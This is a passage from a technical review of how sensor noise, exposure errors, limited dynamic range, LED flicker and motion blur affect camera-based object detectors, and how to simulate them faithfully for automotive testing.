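A pixel with N electrons and a dark noise of D electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of N/√(N + D²), ignoring rounding error. If sensitivity varies from pixel to pixel by a fraction P, the standard's formula has an extra P²N² under the square root. The table gives the results for a sensor with 3 electrons of read noise and negligible dark current.

| Electrons collected | Photon noise (electrons) | Total random noise (electrons) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ratio with 1% pixel differences |
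|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71 |

Read noise dominates when a pixel collects 4 electrons and has almost no effect at 10,000, where differences in sensitivity between pixels add as much noise as photon noise does. Above that level, more light helps less and less, because sensitivity differences of 1% keep the signal-to-noise ratio below 100 however bright the scene is.

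Many tests instead add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation at every pixel. No single value fits all three rows. A standard deviation of 10.4 electrons is right for the middle row, but it gives the darkest pixel a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4 instead of 1.1, and the brightest a ratio of about 960, far higher than any real camera could achieve. A value of 100 electrons would be right for the brightest pixel but would lower the middle pixel's ratio to 1, making a pedestrian in the shade very hard to see.

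Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, measured how noise variance rises with brightness in a phone sensor. They took 30 raw images of two bananas against a dark background and calculated each pixel's mean and variance. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the variance was 0.0002 at a brightness of 0.025, 0.0014 at 0.3 and 0.0029 at 0.7. The slope is about 0.004, which means that about 250 electrons filled the sensor's range at this high gain. At 0.95, the line predicts a variance of 0.0039, but the measured variance was 0.0024 because clipping had cut off the largest upward errors. A simulation therefore has to add noise before it clips the image.

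The usual argument for Gaussian noise is that the sum of many small independent errors follows a bell curve. Azzari and colleagues point out that this justifies only the shape of the distribution. It does not justify assuming that errors are equally strong in every pixel or independent between neighbouring pixels.

### From grain to blotches

Demosaicing correlates the errors of neighbouring pixels. In its simplest form, it fills in a missing green value with the average of the four green pixels around it. If those four have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 5. The green noise then alternates between strong and weak in a checkerboard pattern, and the error of each filled-in value has a correlation of 0.5 with the error of each pixel it was averaged from. White balance makes the noise coloured because, for example, doubling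 the red values also doubles their errors.

Denoising leaves soft blotches, which survive shrinking much better than fine grain does. On the grey wall described earlier, a three-by-three filter reduced the noise's standard deviation from 9 levels to 3. Halving the picture's width and height by averaging every two-by-two block then reduces it only to 2.5, whereas independent noise would fall from 3 to 1.5. Two pictures with equally strong noise at full size can therefore reach the detector with very different amounts of noise.

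The tone curve changes which parts of the picture are noisiest. If the sensor from the table reaches white at 20,000 electrons, a pixel with 10,000 electrons has about ten times as much noise in the raw image as one with 100. After the ISP applies an ordinary gamma curve with a power of 1/2.2, the bright pixel has a noise of 0.8 brightness levels and the dark one 1.1, because the curve stretches dark tones and compresses bright ones. Constant noise is therefore less wrong for finished daylight pictures than for raw images, at least in strength. At night the camera raises the gain. If the sensor then reaches white at 200 electrons, a pixel with 100 has a noise of about 9 levels in the finished picture, and one with 4 has roughly twice that.

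JPEG compression then removes some of the grain and leaves patterns that follow the edges of its eight-by-eight-pixel blocks. Noise in neighbouring pixels is somewhat correlated even before processing. Azzari and colleagues describe how charge in one pixel can influence its neighbours, and *RENOIR* (2014), a collection of real low-light photographs, gives short-range correlation as a reason not to rely on artificial noise. A simulation that adds independent noise to the raw image and then runs the camera's ISP reproduces most of the blotches without modelling them explicitly.

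### The affine model

The simplest realistic model, called the affine or Poisson-Gaussian model, treats noise variance as a linear function of the mean signal and ignores permanent differences between pixels. In 2008, Alessandro Foi and colleagues showed how to fit it to a single raw photograph, using patches that seem uniform in brightness. *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (2026) fits this model separately for each sensor and ISO (gain) setting, then interpolates between the fits to generate noise for unmeasured settings.

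In *TaCOS*, Yan and Dansereau (2024) use the affine model in software that designs robot cameras by testing them in a virtual world. They photographed a printed chart of grey bars with a FLIR Flea3, an industrial camera, and fitted the line V = aI + b, where I is the mean brightness. To simulate a different gain, they multiply a by the ratio of the new gain to the old and b by the square of that ratio. This follows from the EMVA equation, in which photon noise grows with K and dark noise with K². For example, lowering the gain from 15 to 6 decibels reduces a to 35% of its value and b to 13%.

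They fitted the line at 15 decibels with a 30-millisecond exposure, and its predictions matched real images taken at two other combinations of gain and exposure time. This match is better evidence than their comparison of real and rendered images of the grey chart, because they had already used that chart and camera to fit the model. They leave out dark current, which is reasonable at 30 milliseconds unless the sensor is hot.

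Yan and Dansereau also tested the simulator on a vision task. They calibrated three cameras separately, moved a printed target in front of each and counted how many corner-like features a program could match from one image to the next. The cameras ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, but the simulation produced more matches for all of them, which Yan and Dansereau attribute to flaws in the printed target. The result supports using the simulator to choose between cameras. It is weak evidence about night driving, because a lamp lit the target at 2,000 lux and the matching program follows fixed rules instead of learning from examples.

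An affine model also gives the amount of noise to add when a simulation darkens a raw image. Dividing a value of 800 electrons by eight leaves a variance of about 13, whereas a real exposure at that level has a variance of 109 (100 from photons and 9 from read noise). The simulation therefore has to add noise with a standard deviation of 9.8 electrons. *Rawgment* (2022), which trains recognition models on altered raw images, makes this kind of correction and criticises earlier work for treating the original photographs as noise-free.

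### Noise in very dark images

The affine model's usual bell-curve approximation of photon noise fails when a pixel collects only a few electrons. With a mean of 1 electron, a real pixel collects none 37% of the time. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would give an impossible negative count 16% of the time. Drawing the count from a Poisson distribution solves this, but the electronics cause other problems.

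Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, studied sensor noise using evenly lit images and images taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. The dark images contained more extreme values than a bell curve would have. They also had faint horizontal stripes, because all the pixels in a row shared a random offset. A stripe can be visible even when its offset is smaller than the read noise. Averaging 100 pixels along a row reduces a read noise of 3 electrons to 0.3 but leaves a row offset of 1 electron unchanged.

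Their model adds Poisson photon noise, long-tailed read noise, a random offset for each row, and rounding. They draw the read noise from the Tukey lambda distribution, whose shape depends on a parameter λ. *LiteKD-Net* (2026), which still uses this distribution for read noise, gives the formula s(u^λ − (1 − u)^λ)/λ, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn for each pixel and s sets the strength of the noise. At λ = 0.14 the result is close to a bell curve, and lower values of λ make extreme pixel values more common.

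To find out which parts matter, Wei and colleagues trained the same noise-removal network on different kinds of simulated noise and tested it on real dark photographs from a Sony camera. The table shows how close the cleaned images came to well-exposed versions, measured by PSNR in decibels (higher is better).

| Noise in the training images | 1/100 of the exposure | 1/300 of the exposure |
|---|---|---|
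| Constant Gaussian | 36.1 | 31.0 |
| Affine, with photon noise from a bell curve | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| Affine, with Poisson photon noise | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| The same, with long-tailed read noise | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| The same, with row offsets | 39.2 | 36.0 |
| The same, with rounding | 39.3 | 36.3 |
| Real noisy photographs | 38.6 | 36.3 |

In the darkest images, the full model gained 5.3 decibels over constant Gaussian noise, which cuts the typical error by almost half. The long-tailed read noise contributed the most. The gain was much smaller on some other cameras. At 1/200 of the exposure, the full model beat the affine model by 4.4 decibels on a Sony A7S2 but did slightly worse on a Canon EOS 700D (37.6 against 37.9 decibels). Whether a simulation needs the extra parts therefore depends on the sensor, which an engineer can easily check by taking a few images with the lens cap on.

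In low light, even a small error in the black level can tint the picture. An error of 1 electron is invisible in a signal of 10,000 electrons but is 25% of a signal of 4, and white balance then multiplies the error by a different factor in each colour. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021), a later version of Wei's work, adds a colour offset to the model for this reason. According to *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026), the true black level drifts with exposure time and temperature even at a fixed ISO, so the value stored in the image file can be wrong. The paper lists both, along with aperture, lens and filter, among the conditions besides ISO that an accurate low-light calibration has to consider.

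Some researchers avoid modelling the electronics by adding real dark frames to their simulated images. The dark frames contain the camera's actual stripes and extreme pixels, but only for the settings used to record them. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) instead calibrates the noise of each pixel separately, because a single value for the whole sensor hides pixel-to-pixel differences that become visible in dim light.

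### Learned noise generators

A neural network can learn to imitate noise from examples, including parts that nobody has described in a formula. But *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) cites earlier findings that such networks do poorly on extremely dark raw images, and many need new training data for every camera. For a safety test, another drawback is that engineers can't easily check individual parts of the noise against measurements.

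*Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (Lin, Morris and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A network estimates eight numbers from a real noisy picture, which set the strength of photon noise, read noise, rounding, bands and repeating patterns. Ordinary formulas then use these numbers to add noise to a clean picture. To train the network, Lin and colleagues darkened clean pictures, added noise with random settings and had the network recover those settings. The method needs no camera data and works on finished pictures, so it suits the many datasets without raw files. However, it doesn't model the blotchy noise that denoising and compression produce.

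### Tests with detectors

Most comparisons of noise models measure how well a network removes noise, and few test object detectors directly. Lin and colleagues trained detectors on their simulated dark pictures and report a best-case improvement of 62% in average precision. But training on simulated noise can make a detector more robust even if that noise doesn't predict where an existing detector will fail.

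Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, come closer to answering that question. They tested a person detector, which takes raw images, on real Sony camera photographs containing 9,650 labelled views of people. The detector did about equally well at every light level. But fewer than 100 of the views of people averaged less than 100 electrons per pixel, so the photographs could show little about very dim light.

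Pais and colleagues darkened raw images of 500 brightly lit people step by step, reducing the number of electrons and matching the noise to the sensor. mAP fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody. The signal-to-noise ratio of a sensor with 3 electrons of read noise also reaches 1 at this level, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the darkest people in the dataset were also at about 3.5 electrons. The decline may also be partly due to the images becoming darker, because the simulation left the gain unchanged, whereas a real camera would usually raise it at night.

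In a separate experiment, Pais and colleagues also matched the gain. They paired brightly lit people with people in real dark photographs who filled about the same area of the image. They darkened the bright images to the same number of electrons and the same ISO as their dark partners, once with matched noise and once by only scaling down the pixel values. They did this three times, with 500 new pairs each time. Matched noise brought the detector's scores consistently closer to those on the real dark photographs. For mAP and for average precision at IoU thresholds of 0.6 and 0.75, the difference from the real photographs' scores was within the error bars only when the noise was matched.

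At an IoU threshold of 0.8, neither version agreed with the real photographs. The detector may have responded to a remaining difference in the images, but Pais and colleagues suggest the labels could also be responsible, since people draw less accurate boxes in dark pictures and the simulated ones keep their daylight labels. The simpler version also had too little noise, so the experiment shows that leaving noise out is a mistake, but it did not test constant Gaussian noise of the right average strength. The choice of noise model may not matter much in daylight, since small amounts of noise hardly affected the results in two daylight-like tasks. A night test needs noise calibrated to the camera, but three runs with one detector and one camera are not enough to establish how elaborate that calibration must be.

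## Exposure errors and limited dynamic range

Noise sets the lower limit of what a sensor can record, and the amount of charge its pixels can hold sets the upper limit. If a scene spans a wider range of light than fits between these limits, the camera loses the shadows, the highlights or both, depending on the exposure.

### Full well, clipping and the noise floor

A pixel's full-well capacity is the largest number of electrons it can hold, and the pixel clips when it reaches that limit. A signal weaker than the read noise is lost in it, so engineers call the read noise level the noise floor. Dynamic range is the full-well capacity divided by the noise floor, usually given in decibels as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. For a sensor whose pixels hold 10,000 electrons and have 3 electrons of read noise, the ratio is about 3,300, or 70 decibels.

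The 70-decibel figure overstates the usable range. With photon noise included, a pixel with 3 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.9. If a detector needed a ratio of 3, the darkest usable pixel would hold about 15 electrons and the range would shrink to about 57 decibels. Raising the gain eightfold also shrinks the range, from 70 to 52 decibels with the same read noise, because the converter reaches its largest number at 1,250 electrons, long before the pixel is full.

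*Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) gives the range of a typical outdoor scene as 120 decibels, a ratio of one million to one. The table uses invented light levels to show what the 70-decibel sensor would record of such a scene at a tunnel exit with each of two exposure times.

| Part of the scene | Relative light | Electrons in 15 milliseconds | Electrons in 0.05 milliseconds |
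|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wall deep in the tunnel | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Car in the tunnel | 50 | 150 | 0.5 |
| Road just before the exit | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Sunlit road outside | 30,000 | Clipped | 300 |
| White van in the sun | 100,000 | Clipped | 1,000 |
| Sun glinting off the van | 1,000,000 | Clipped | 10,000 |

The long exposure shows the car in the tunnel clearly but turns everything outside the same white, so the van is indistinguishable from the road. The short exposure shows the van, but the car in the tunnel produces only half an electron per pixel and is invisible. A 1.5-millisecond exposure would keep the sunlit road just below clipping and leave the car faintly visible, at 15 electrons per pixel, but would still not show the van or the dark wall.

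Light that scatters in the lens makes these problems worse. In *ISETHDR*, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) used a phone to photograph a cyclist riding in front of a car's headlamps on a road at night. As the exposure grew from 5 to 40 milliseconds, the cyclist first became easier to see, then partly disappeared behind the spreading glare. Their simulation of the same phone produced glare of about the same size.

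### The auto-exposure loop

A camera chooses its exposure from images it has already taken. A simple version of the loop has five steps:

1. Metering: the camera averages the pixel values of the latest raw image, over the whole frame or a chosen part.
2. Target: it compares the average with a fixed target, such as half the largest possible value.
3. Correction: it multiplies the exposure by the target divided by the average.
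4. Setting: it lengthens the exposure time up to a limit, such as 15 milliseconds, and then raises the gain.
5. Delay: the new setting takes effect in the next frame at the earliest.

Suppose that a car leaves a tunnel and an evenly lit scene becomes 64 times brighter. Without clipping, the average pixel value would be 32 times the maximum, but every pixel clips, so the camera measures an average equal to the maximum. The rule therefore only halves the exposure at each step, and the camera needs six steps to correct it, producing six white frames in a row. At 30 frames per second and 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 5.6 metres during those frames. If the light instead falls by a factor of 64, nothing clips, so the measured average is accurate and one correction is enough. Real scenes are less extreme because some pixels usually stay below the clipping point.

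Many auto-exposure loops also smooth their corrections to prevent flicker. Onzon and colleagues move the exposure only a tenth of the way to its target value in each frame, on a logarithmic scale. After a tenfold error, the first correction changes the exposure by a factor of 1.26, and it takes 17 frames to bring the error below a factor of 1.5. The farm robot in *Camera Sensor Arrangement for Crop/Weed Detection Accuracy in Agronomic Images* changes its exposure time by 20% at a time until a white panel in view reaches 90 to 98% of the maximum value. A sixteenfold change would take about 12 corrections, which is acceptable in a field but slow at a tunnel exit.

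The choice of metering region can ruin an image even in steady light. Averaging the whole frame keeps the overall brightness reasonable, but *An Automatic Exposure Method of Plane Array Remote Sensing Image* found that it did not limit the overexposed area in images from a remote-sensing camera. On a road, a bright sky can lower the exposure so much that cars in the shade disappear.

Onzon, Mannan and Heide replaced the fixed rule with a neural network that they trained together with the detector. The network receives brightness histograms from 59 regions of the image, along with some of the detector's features, and can change the exposure by a factor of up to ten per frame. To test it, they simulated 400 pairs of consecutive frames. They gave the first frame of each pair a wrong exposure, let each method correct the exposure of the second, and measured the detector's mAP on the second frame,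 in per cent.

| Error in the first frame | Average metering | Neural auto-exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Factor of 4 | 30.0 | 34.1 |
| Factor of 10 | 26.8 | 33.4 |

They then mounted two cameras side by side on a car and drove through European cities and tunnels in daylight. On 3,140 frames per camera, the neural method scored 32.4% and average metering scored 28.8%. The 3.6-point gap is close to the simulated gap for small exposure errors, as one would expect if most frames on a drive are exposed nearly correctly.

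Training made a much bigger difference than the exposure method. With average metering, the detector's score after the smallest exposure error rose from 18.9% to 30.9% once Onzon and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on images from the simulated camera. If a detector fails on simulated exposures, a tester should therefore first check that it works on correctly exposed images from the same simulated camera.

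*JOCA* (2025) extends task-driven control to the camera itself by optimising hardware settings and the control program together. This outperformed optimising them separately, especially in low light and fast motion.

### How much detection suffers

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, measured how wrong exposure affects car detection on simulated city streets. They trained a detector from scratch on 3,000 images and tested it on 750 others. They summarized its performance by the distance at which average precision for cars falls to 0.5, which can be read as the detector's reach.

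| Light on the sensor | Exposure time | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lux | 12 milliseconds | 125 m |
| 500 lux | 0.12 milliseconds | 140 m |
| 500 lux | 0.012 milliseconds | 100 m |
| 10 lux | 12 milliseconds | 130 m |
| 10 lux | 0.12 or 0.012 milliseconds | 35 m or less |

Underexposure in dim light did by far the most damage. An exposure 100 times too long in bright light caused a surprisingly small loss. The loss would probably be larger for a camera whose exposure suddenly goes wrong, because its detector would have been trained on well-exposed images. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on images from the simulated camera, so the networks could learn to use whatever detail was left.

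They also compared two ways of choosing the exposure. One metered a central region covering about a hundredth of the image. The other, exposure bracketing, took all three exposures from the table and kept the brightest unclipped value at each pixel. Average precision was about the same for both. In one scene, however, a shiny white car filled the metered region, which led to a very short exposure, and the detector missed a red car in the shadow of a building that it found with bracketing. Such scenes were too rare to affect the average, so Liu and colleagues suggest finding them by looking for images where bracketing does better.

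Pixel size mattered more. On a sensor of fixed area, shrinking the pixels from 6 microns to 1.5 microns increased the detection range from about 55 metres to about 110 metres. In the group's earlier comparison, going from 6 to 3 microns added only about 5 metres, but that detector was trained on ordinary photographs rather than on images from each simulated camera. Both results come from daytime scenes, which favour small pixels.

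The tone curve hardly affected performance when the detector was trained from scratch on each version of the images in daylight. One version used a fixed power of 0.1, which makes the images look extremely washed out. Another chose the power for each image to bring the average to 20% of the sensor's range. The detector did equally well on both versions and on raw images. These results give no reason to think that an existing detector would tolerate a sudden change of curve.

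Lin, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*, studied one object, a stop sign, at many exposure times. Their simulator starts from the light level in lux, uses the spectrum of daylight to convert this into energy at each wavelength, and divides by the energy of one photon to get the number of photons. It then multiplies by the quantum efficiency, the pixel area, the fraction of light the lens lets through and the exposure time to get the number of electrons. Finally, it blurs the sign, adds noise and rounds to whole numbers.

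At 50 lux, the widely used detector YOLOv5m needed an exposure of at least 1 millisecond to recognise a sign 100 pixels wide, and at least 5 milliseconds for one 32 pixels wide. Pixels began to clip at about 20 milliseconds, but the detector still recognised stationary signs with high confidence up to about 75 to 84 milliseconds, perhaps because the darker parts of the sign take longer to clip. A text-recognition program could read the word on the smallest sign only at exposures up to 40 milliseconds.

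When the sign crossed the image at 200 pixels per second, the upper limit on exposure time fell from 75 milliseconds to 20 for the smallest sign, but only from 84 to 78 for the largest. At 20 milliseconds, the smallest sign smears over 4 of its 32 pixels. An exposure that suits a nearby sign can therefore be too long for a distant one.

The study also found that common measures of image quality can improve as clipping begins. Clipped pixels all have the same value, so their noise disappears, and the measured signal-to-noise ratio along an edge jumped at an exposure of 20 milliseconds even though the image was losing information. Tuning exposure by that measure alone could produce a white image. The exact times apply only to this setup, which used a grey stop sign, one detector and a sensor that exposes all its rows at once.

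### Combining several exposures

Many car cameras extend their dynamic range by combining a long exposure for the shadows with one or more short ones for the highlights. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) puts the range of such sensors at 120 to 140 decibels, though a scene with low sun or a tunnel exit can reach 180. To merge the images, the camera divides each by its exposure so that the same surface has the same value in all of them. It then averages them at each pixel, giving clipped values zero weight and noisy values little weight.

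Noise in the merged image changes abruptly where one exposure takes over from the next. In the tunnel example, a pixel just below clipping in the 15-millisecond image has 10,000 electrons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. A slightly brighter neighbour has to come from the 0.05-millisecond image, where it has 33 electrons and a ratio of 5. A smooth wall that brightens towards the exit therefore turns grainy along a line where the scene has no edge. If the short exposure were a sixteenth of the long one, the ratio would fall only to 25, so sensors with a very wide range use three or more captures to keep the steps between exposures small.

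Moving objects cause another artefact, because the captures differ in length or start at different times. If a short exposure follows a 15-millisecond one, a car crossing the image at 500 pixels per second moves 7.5 pixels between their starts. Some pixels along the car's outline then come from its old position and some from its new one, so the car can have a double edge or a partly transparent border.

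Split-pixel sensors reduce this problem by placing a large and a small photodetector in each pixel and exposing both in the same shot. In *ISETHDR*, Liu, Shah and Wandell simulated a split-pixel sensor whose small photodetector is 100 times less sensitive than the large one. The sensor reads the large photodetector twice, at high and low gain, and uses the small one where the large one has clipped. If both photodetectors held the same charge and had the same read noise, the factor of 100 would add 40 decibels of dynamic range. The design reduces light-sensitive area and resolution, and makes the sensor more expensive.

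Across all the simulated country roads, average precision for cars was 0.39 with or without the extra captures. For people it rose from 0.224 to 0.244, which the paper does not count as a significant gain. But in individual scenes, the merged image preserved both the inside of a tunnel and the view beyond it, and showed a motorcyclist whom headlamp glare had hidden. The scenes were static, so this comparison could not reveal errors on moving objects. A test of a high-dynamic-range camera needs scenes with extreme contrast and movement, and a set of ordinary road scenes would include few of these.

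Merging exposures to make a pleasant picture can also discard detail that a detector could use. Onzon, Bömer and colleagues instead feed each exposure into the detector and combine the resulting features, so the network can select the most useful exposure at each location. This raised mAP by 2.7 points over conventional merging.

Other designs avoid merging. A modulo sensor resets a pixel to zero when it fills up, so a pixel that should hold 23,000 electrons records 3,000. Software then works out the missing 20,000 from the surrounding pixels. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that the detector YOLOv10 did about as well with processed modulo images as with high-dynamic-range ones, and much better than with clipped ones. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging*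 (2026) proposes a network that sets a separate exposure time for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. A fast car could then be blurrier in one block than in the next, and no standard blur test includes this artefact.

### Flickering LED lights

Many LED lamps switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, but a short camera exposure can fall entirely between two pulses. AutoSens' *Major Car Brands encouraged to contribute to vital standards work* quotes a vision engineer at the parts maker Valeo who gives traffic lights as an example. If a traffic light pulses 100 times per second and is lit for 2 of every 10 milliseconds, a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure misses the pulse 70% of the time and records the lamp as off. At 25 frames per second, each frame starts exactly four pulse cycles after the previous one, so if one frame misses the light, the following frames miss it too.

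An exposure of at least 8 milliseconds would always catch some light from the lamp, but on the 70-decibel sensor, the sunlit road from the table clips after 1.7 milliseconds. A split-pixel sensor can expose a photodetector with a hundredth of the sensitivity for the full 8 milliseconds, because it would collect only 480 electrons from the road in that time. According to *SoK* (2024), a review of the security of car cameras, many automotive sensors already reduce LED flicker, often with proprietary methods. These methods are hard to simulate without the manufacturer's help.

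Flickering indoor light can also affect a detector. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) describes an experiment with motionless models and uncompressed video, in which the number of detected objects differed significantly with and without flickering fluorescent light. Even without flicker, one detector's counts varied by up to 14% between frames. A flicker test therefore needs a control run under steady light, or the tester may mistake the detector's own instability for an effect of the flicker.

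To simulate flicker, a program has to calculate how much of each pulse from a lamp falls within the exposure and scale only that lamp's light accordingly, before any clipping. The *ISETHDR* scenes suit this because they store the light from the sky, headlamps, street lamps and other sources separately.

### Simulating a wrong exposure

Testers commonly take the shortcut of multiplying the pixel values of a finished picture, which ignores the tone curve. If a tester divides every value by eight to simulate an eighth of the exposure, a grey of 128 becomes 16. Under an ordinary gamma curve with a power of 1/2.2, that corresponds to about 1/97 of the original light. The detector may then fail at a much shorter exposure than the one given in the test report.

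As with a darkened raw image, the result has too little noise, and clipped areas stay clipped. At night, a lamp can be 10,000 to a million times brighter than the dark parts of the scene, and according to *ISETHDR*, the lamp's true brightness is difficult or impossible to work out from an ordinary finished picture.

Some testers send the altered picture through a simulated ISP, which applies the tone curve a second time. A surface at 20% of full brightness has a value of 123 after one gamma curve and 183 after two. The shadows look grey and the contrast is too low, even if the exposure factor is 1.

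A correct simulation works with values proportional to light:

1. Start from a rendered scene or a merged set of exposures that covers a wider range than the target camera. An ordinary raw image will do if the areas of interest have not clipped.
2. Convert the values to the expected number of electrons at the new exposure time.
3. Add photon noise, then limit each pixel to its full-well capacity.
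4. Add read noise, apply the gain and black level, round to whole numbers, and limit the result to the largest value the converter can produce.
5. Run the ISP once. White balance has to come after clipping, because green pixels usually fill up first and the colours of a real highlight change as they do.
6. For video, meter the simulated frame and use the result to set the exposure of the next one.

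If the source images already contain noise, step 3 should add only the missing part. Onzon, Mannan and Heide did this with images from a car camera with a dynamic range of 140 decibels. They saved each scene as three finished images of different brightness, undid the tone curves, merged the results and simulated a 12-bit camera with a much smaller range. Finished images can therefore serve as a source if they cover enough range and the tester knows how the ISP processed them.

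### Detectors that take raw images

Several groups train detectors directly on raw images to use detail that the ISP would discard. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AODRaw, which contains 7,785 real raw images taken in daylight, low light, rain and fog. The benefit depended on the detector. Deformable DETR scored an mAP of 20.5% on raw images and 16.6% on finished ones, while Cascade R-CNN scored 18.1% and 18.4%.

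Most values in a raw image are close to black. Without a gamma curve to spread them out, Cascade R-CNN scored only 16.8% on raw images. Wang and colleagues replaced the detector's first layer with one that estimates how bright each region is and processes the green pixels separately from the red and blue ones. The red and blue pixels can still show an object's outline after the green ones have clipped. The new layer raised the score to 23.3%. In low light, the score rose from 16.1% with finished pictures to 20.9% with the new layer.

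They also simulated exposure errors on PascalRAW, a collection of daylight images. A plain detector trained on raw images scored 87.7% at normal exposure, 87.7% on overexposed images and 80.3% on dark ones. With the new first layer, the scores were 88.7%, 88.5% and 84.7%. Overexposure had almost no effect on either detector, probably because the simulation clipped few of the labelled objects, since no detector can use detail that the sensor never recorded. Tests of overexposure should report the share of each object's pixels that are clipped, so that readers can check for this.

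## Motion blur and rolling shutter

A pixel adds up the light that reaches it while the shutter is open. If the camera or an object moves during that time, light from each point in the scene spreads over several pixels and causes motion blur. A rolling shutter makes moving objects lean or bend. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but not this distortion.

### The length of the smear

For sideways motion, the length of the blur in pixels is

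b = f × v × t / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, v the sideways speed relative to the camera, t the exposure time and Z the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away that moves at 10 metres per second smears over 10 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure, and over 1 pixel in a 1-millisecond one. At 50 metres the 10-millisecond smear shrinks to 2 pixels, but the object also looks five times smaller, so the smear covers the same share of it.

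If the camera turns at half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second, everything near the centre of the image smears by about 5 pixels in 10 milliseconds, whatever its distance. Small, distant objects therefore lose the most detail when a car turns or shakes. When the car drives straight, points in the image move outwards from the spot it is heading for, and those near that spot hardly smear.

Exposure time also affects the noise, so a night test that lengthens the blur without changing the noise does not simulate a real camera. In *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022), several cameras photographed the same dark scenes at different exposures. Combining the detections from these images helped, as long as none was too noisy or too blurred.

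### Four ways to simulate motion blur

The method that needs the least computation uses a kernel, a small grid of weights that spreads every pixel over its neighbours in the same way. Ten equal weights in a row give a 10-pixel blur. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) uses random camera paths as kernels, some jerky and some almost straight. A single kernel models a small camera rotation fairly well, but it is a poor model of the view from a car passing a parked van, because it blurs the van and the distant houses equally. It also cannot blur a moving cyclist while keeping the background sharp.

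Depth-aware blur smears nearby objects more than distant ones. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) turn a photograph into a cloud of points using the depth at each pixel, which another network can estimate if it hasn't been measured. They move a virtual camera along a short path, render the view from each position, fill the gaps that open up behind nearby objects, and combine the views. The scene itself doesn't move, so a running child is blurred no more than a wall at the same distance.

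Kar and colleagues set the strength of each level so that its average structural similarity (SSIM) to the clean images equals that of the plain kernel. Even so, classifiers respond differently to the two kinds of blur. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), ResNet-50 lost 33 percentage points of accuracy under the plain kernel and 26 under depth-aware sideways blur. DeiT, a newer type of network, lost 14 and 17 points, so no fixed correction could turn one set of results into the other.

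Another method averages the frames of a high-speed video, which captures moving objects as well as camera motion. At 240 frames per second, an object crossing the image at 1,000 pixels per second jumps about 4 pixels between frames, so a thin pole can appear in the averaged image as a row of faint copies. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) inserts computed frames to raise the rate fourfold, which would cut these jumps to about 1 pixel. *RealX3D* (2025) avoids high-speed video by reconstructing a real scene in three dimensions and averaging 64 views along a camera path a few centimetres long.

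Averaging can also simulate very long exposures. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) averages 150 video frames to simulate a 10-second exposure for robots navigating in the dark. This moving average changes more smoothly than a series of separate exposures would, so the study repeats the trials with real long exposures.

A ray tracer can simulate motion blur without combining separate frames. It assigns each ray a random time within the exposure and places the camera and all objects where they would be at that time. The blur then has no gaps, but the image is grainy unless the program traces many rays per pixel, and the method works only for computer-generated scenes.

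### Linear light and clipped lamps

Averaging frames simulates motion blur correctly only when pixel values are proportional to light. Suppose a white lorry covers a black background for half of a pixel's exposure. The pixel receives half of the full light, which a gamma curve with a power of 1/2.2 turns into a value of 186. Averaging the gamma-encoded values of 255 and 0 gives 128, which corresponds to only 22% of the full light. Blur made from finished pictures therefore makes dark objects too wide and bright ones too narrow. *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that blur builds up in the raw signal, before the ISP applies its non-linear steps.

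Applying a blur kernel to a finished picture makes the streak from a clipped lamp too dark, even if the gamma curve is undone first. If the headlamp from the earlier out-of-focus example moves 10 pixels during the exposure, the camera records a solid white streak. A kernel applied to the finished picture leaves a faint line with a value of 26 out of 255. Undoing the gamma curve first raises the value to 90, which is still far from white. Real night images contain many white streaks like this, but a test made by applying kernels to finished pictures would contain almost none.

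Rendered scenes and merged exposures avoid this problem, but with ordinary photographs someone has to guess the lamp's true brightness. *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (Rim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) marks the clipped pixels in each sharp frame and blurs these marks along with the picture. It then multiplies the blurred marks by a random factor between 0.25 and 1.75, adds them to the blurred picture and clips the sum. For out-of-focus lights, *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) also adds the missing energy before blurring.

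### Simulated and real blur of the same scenes

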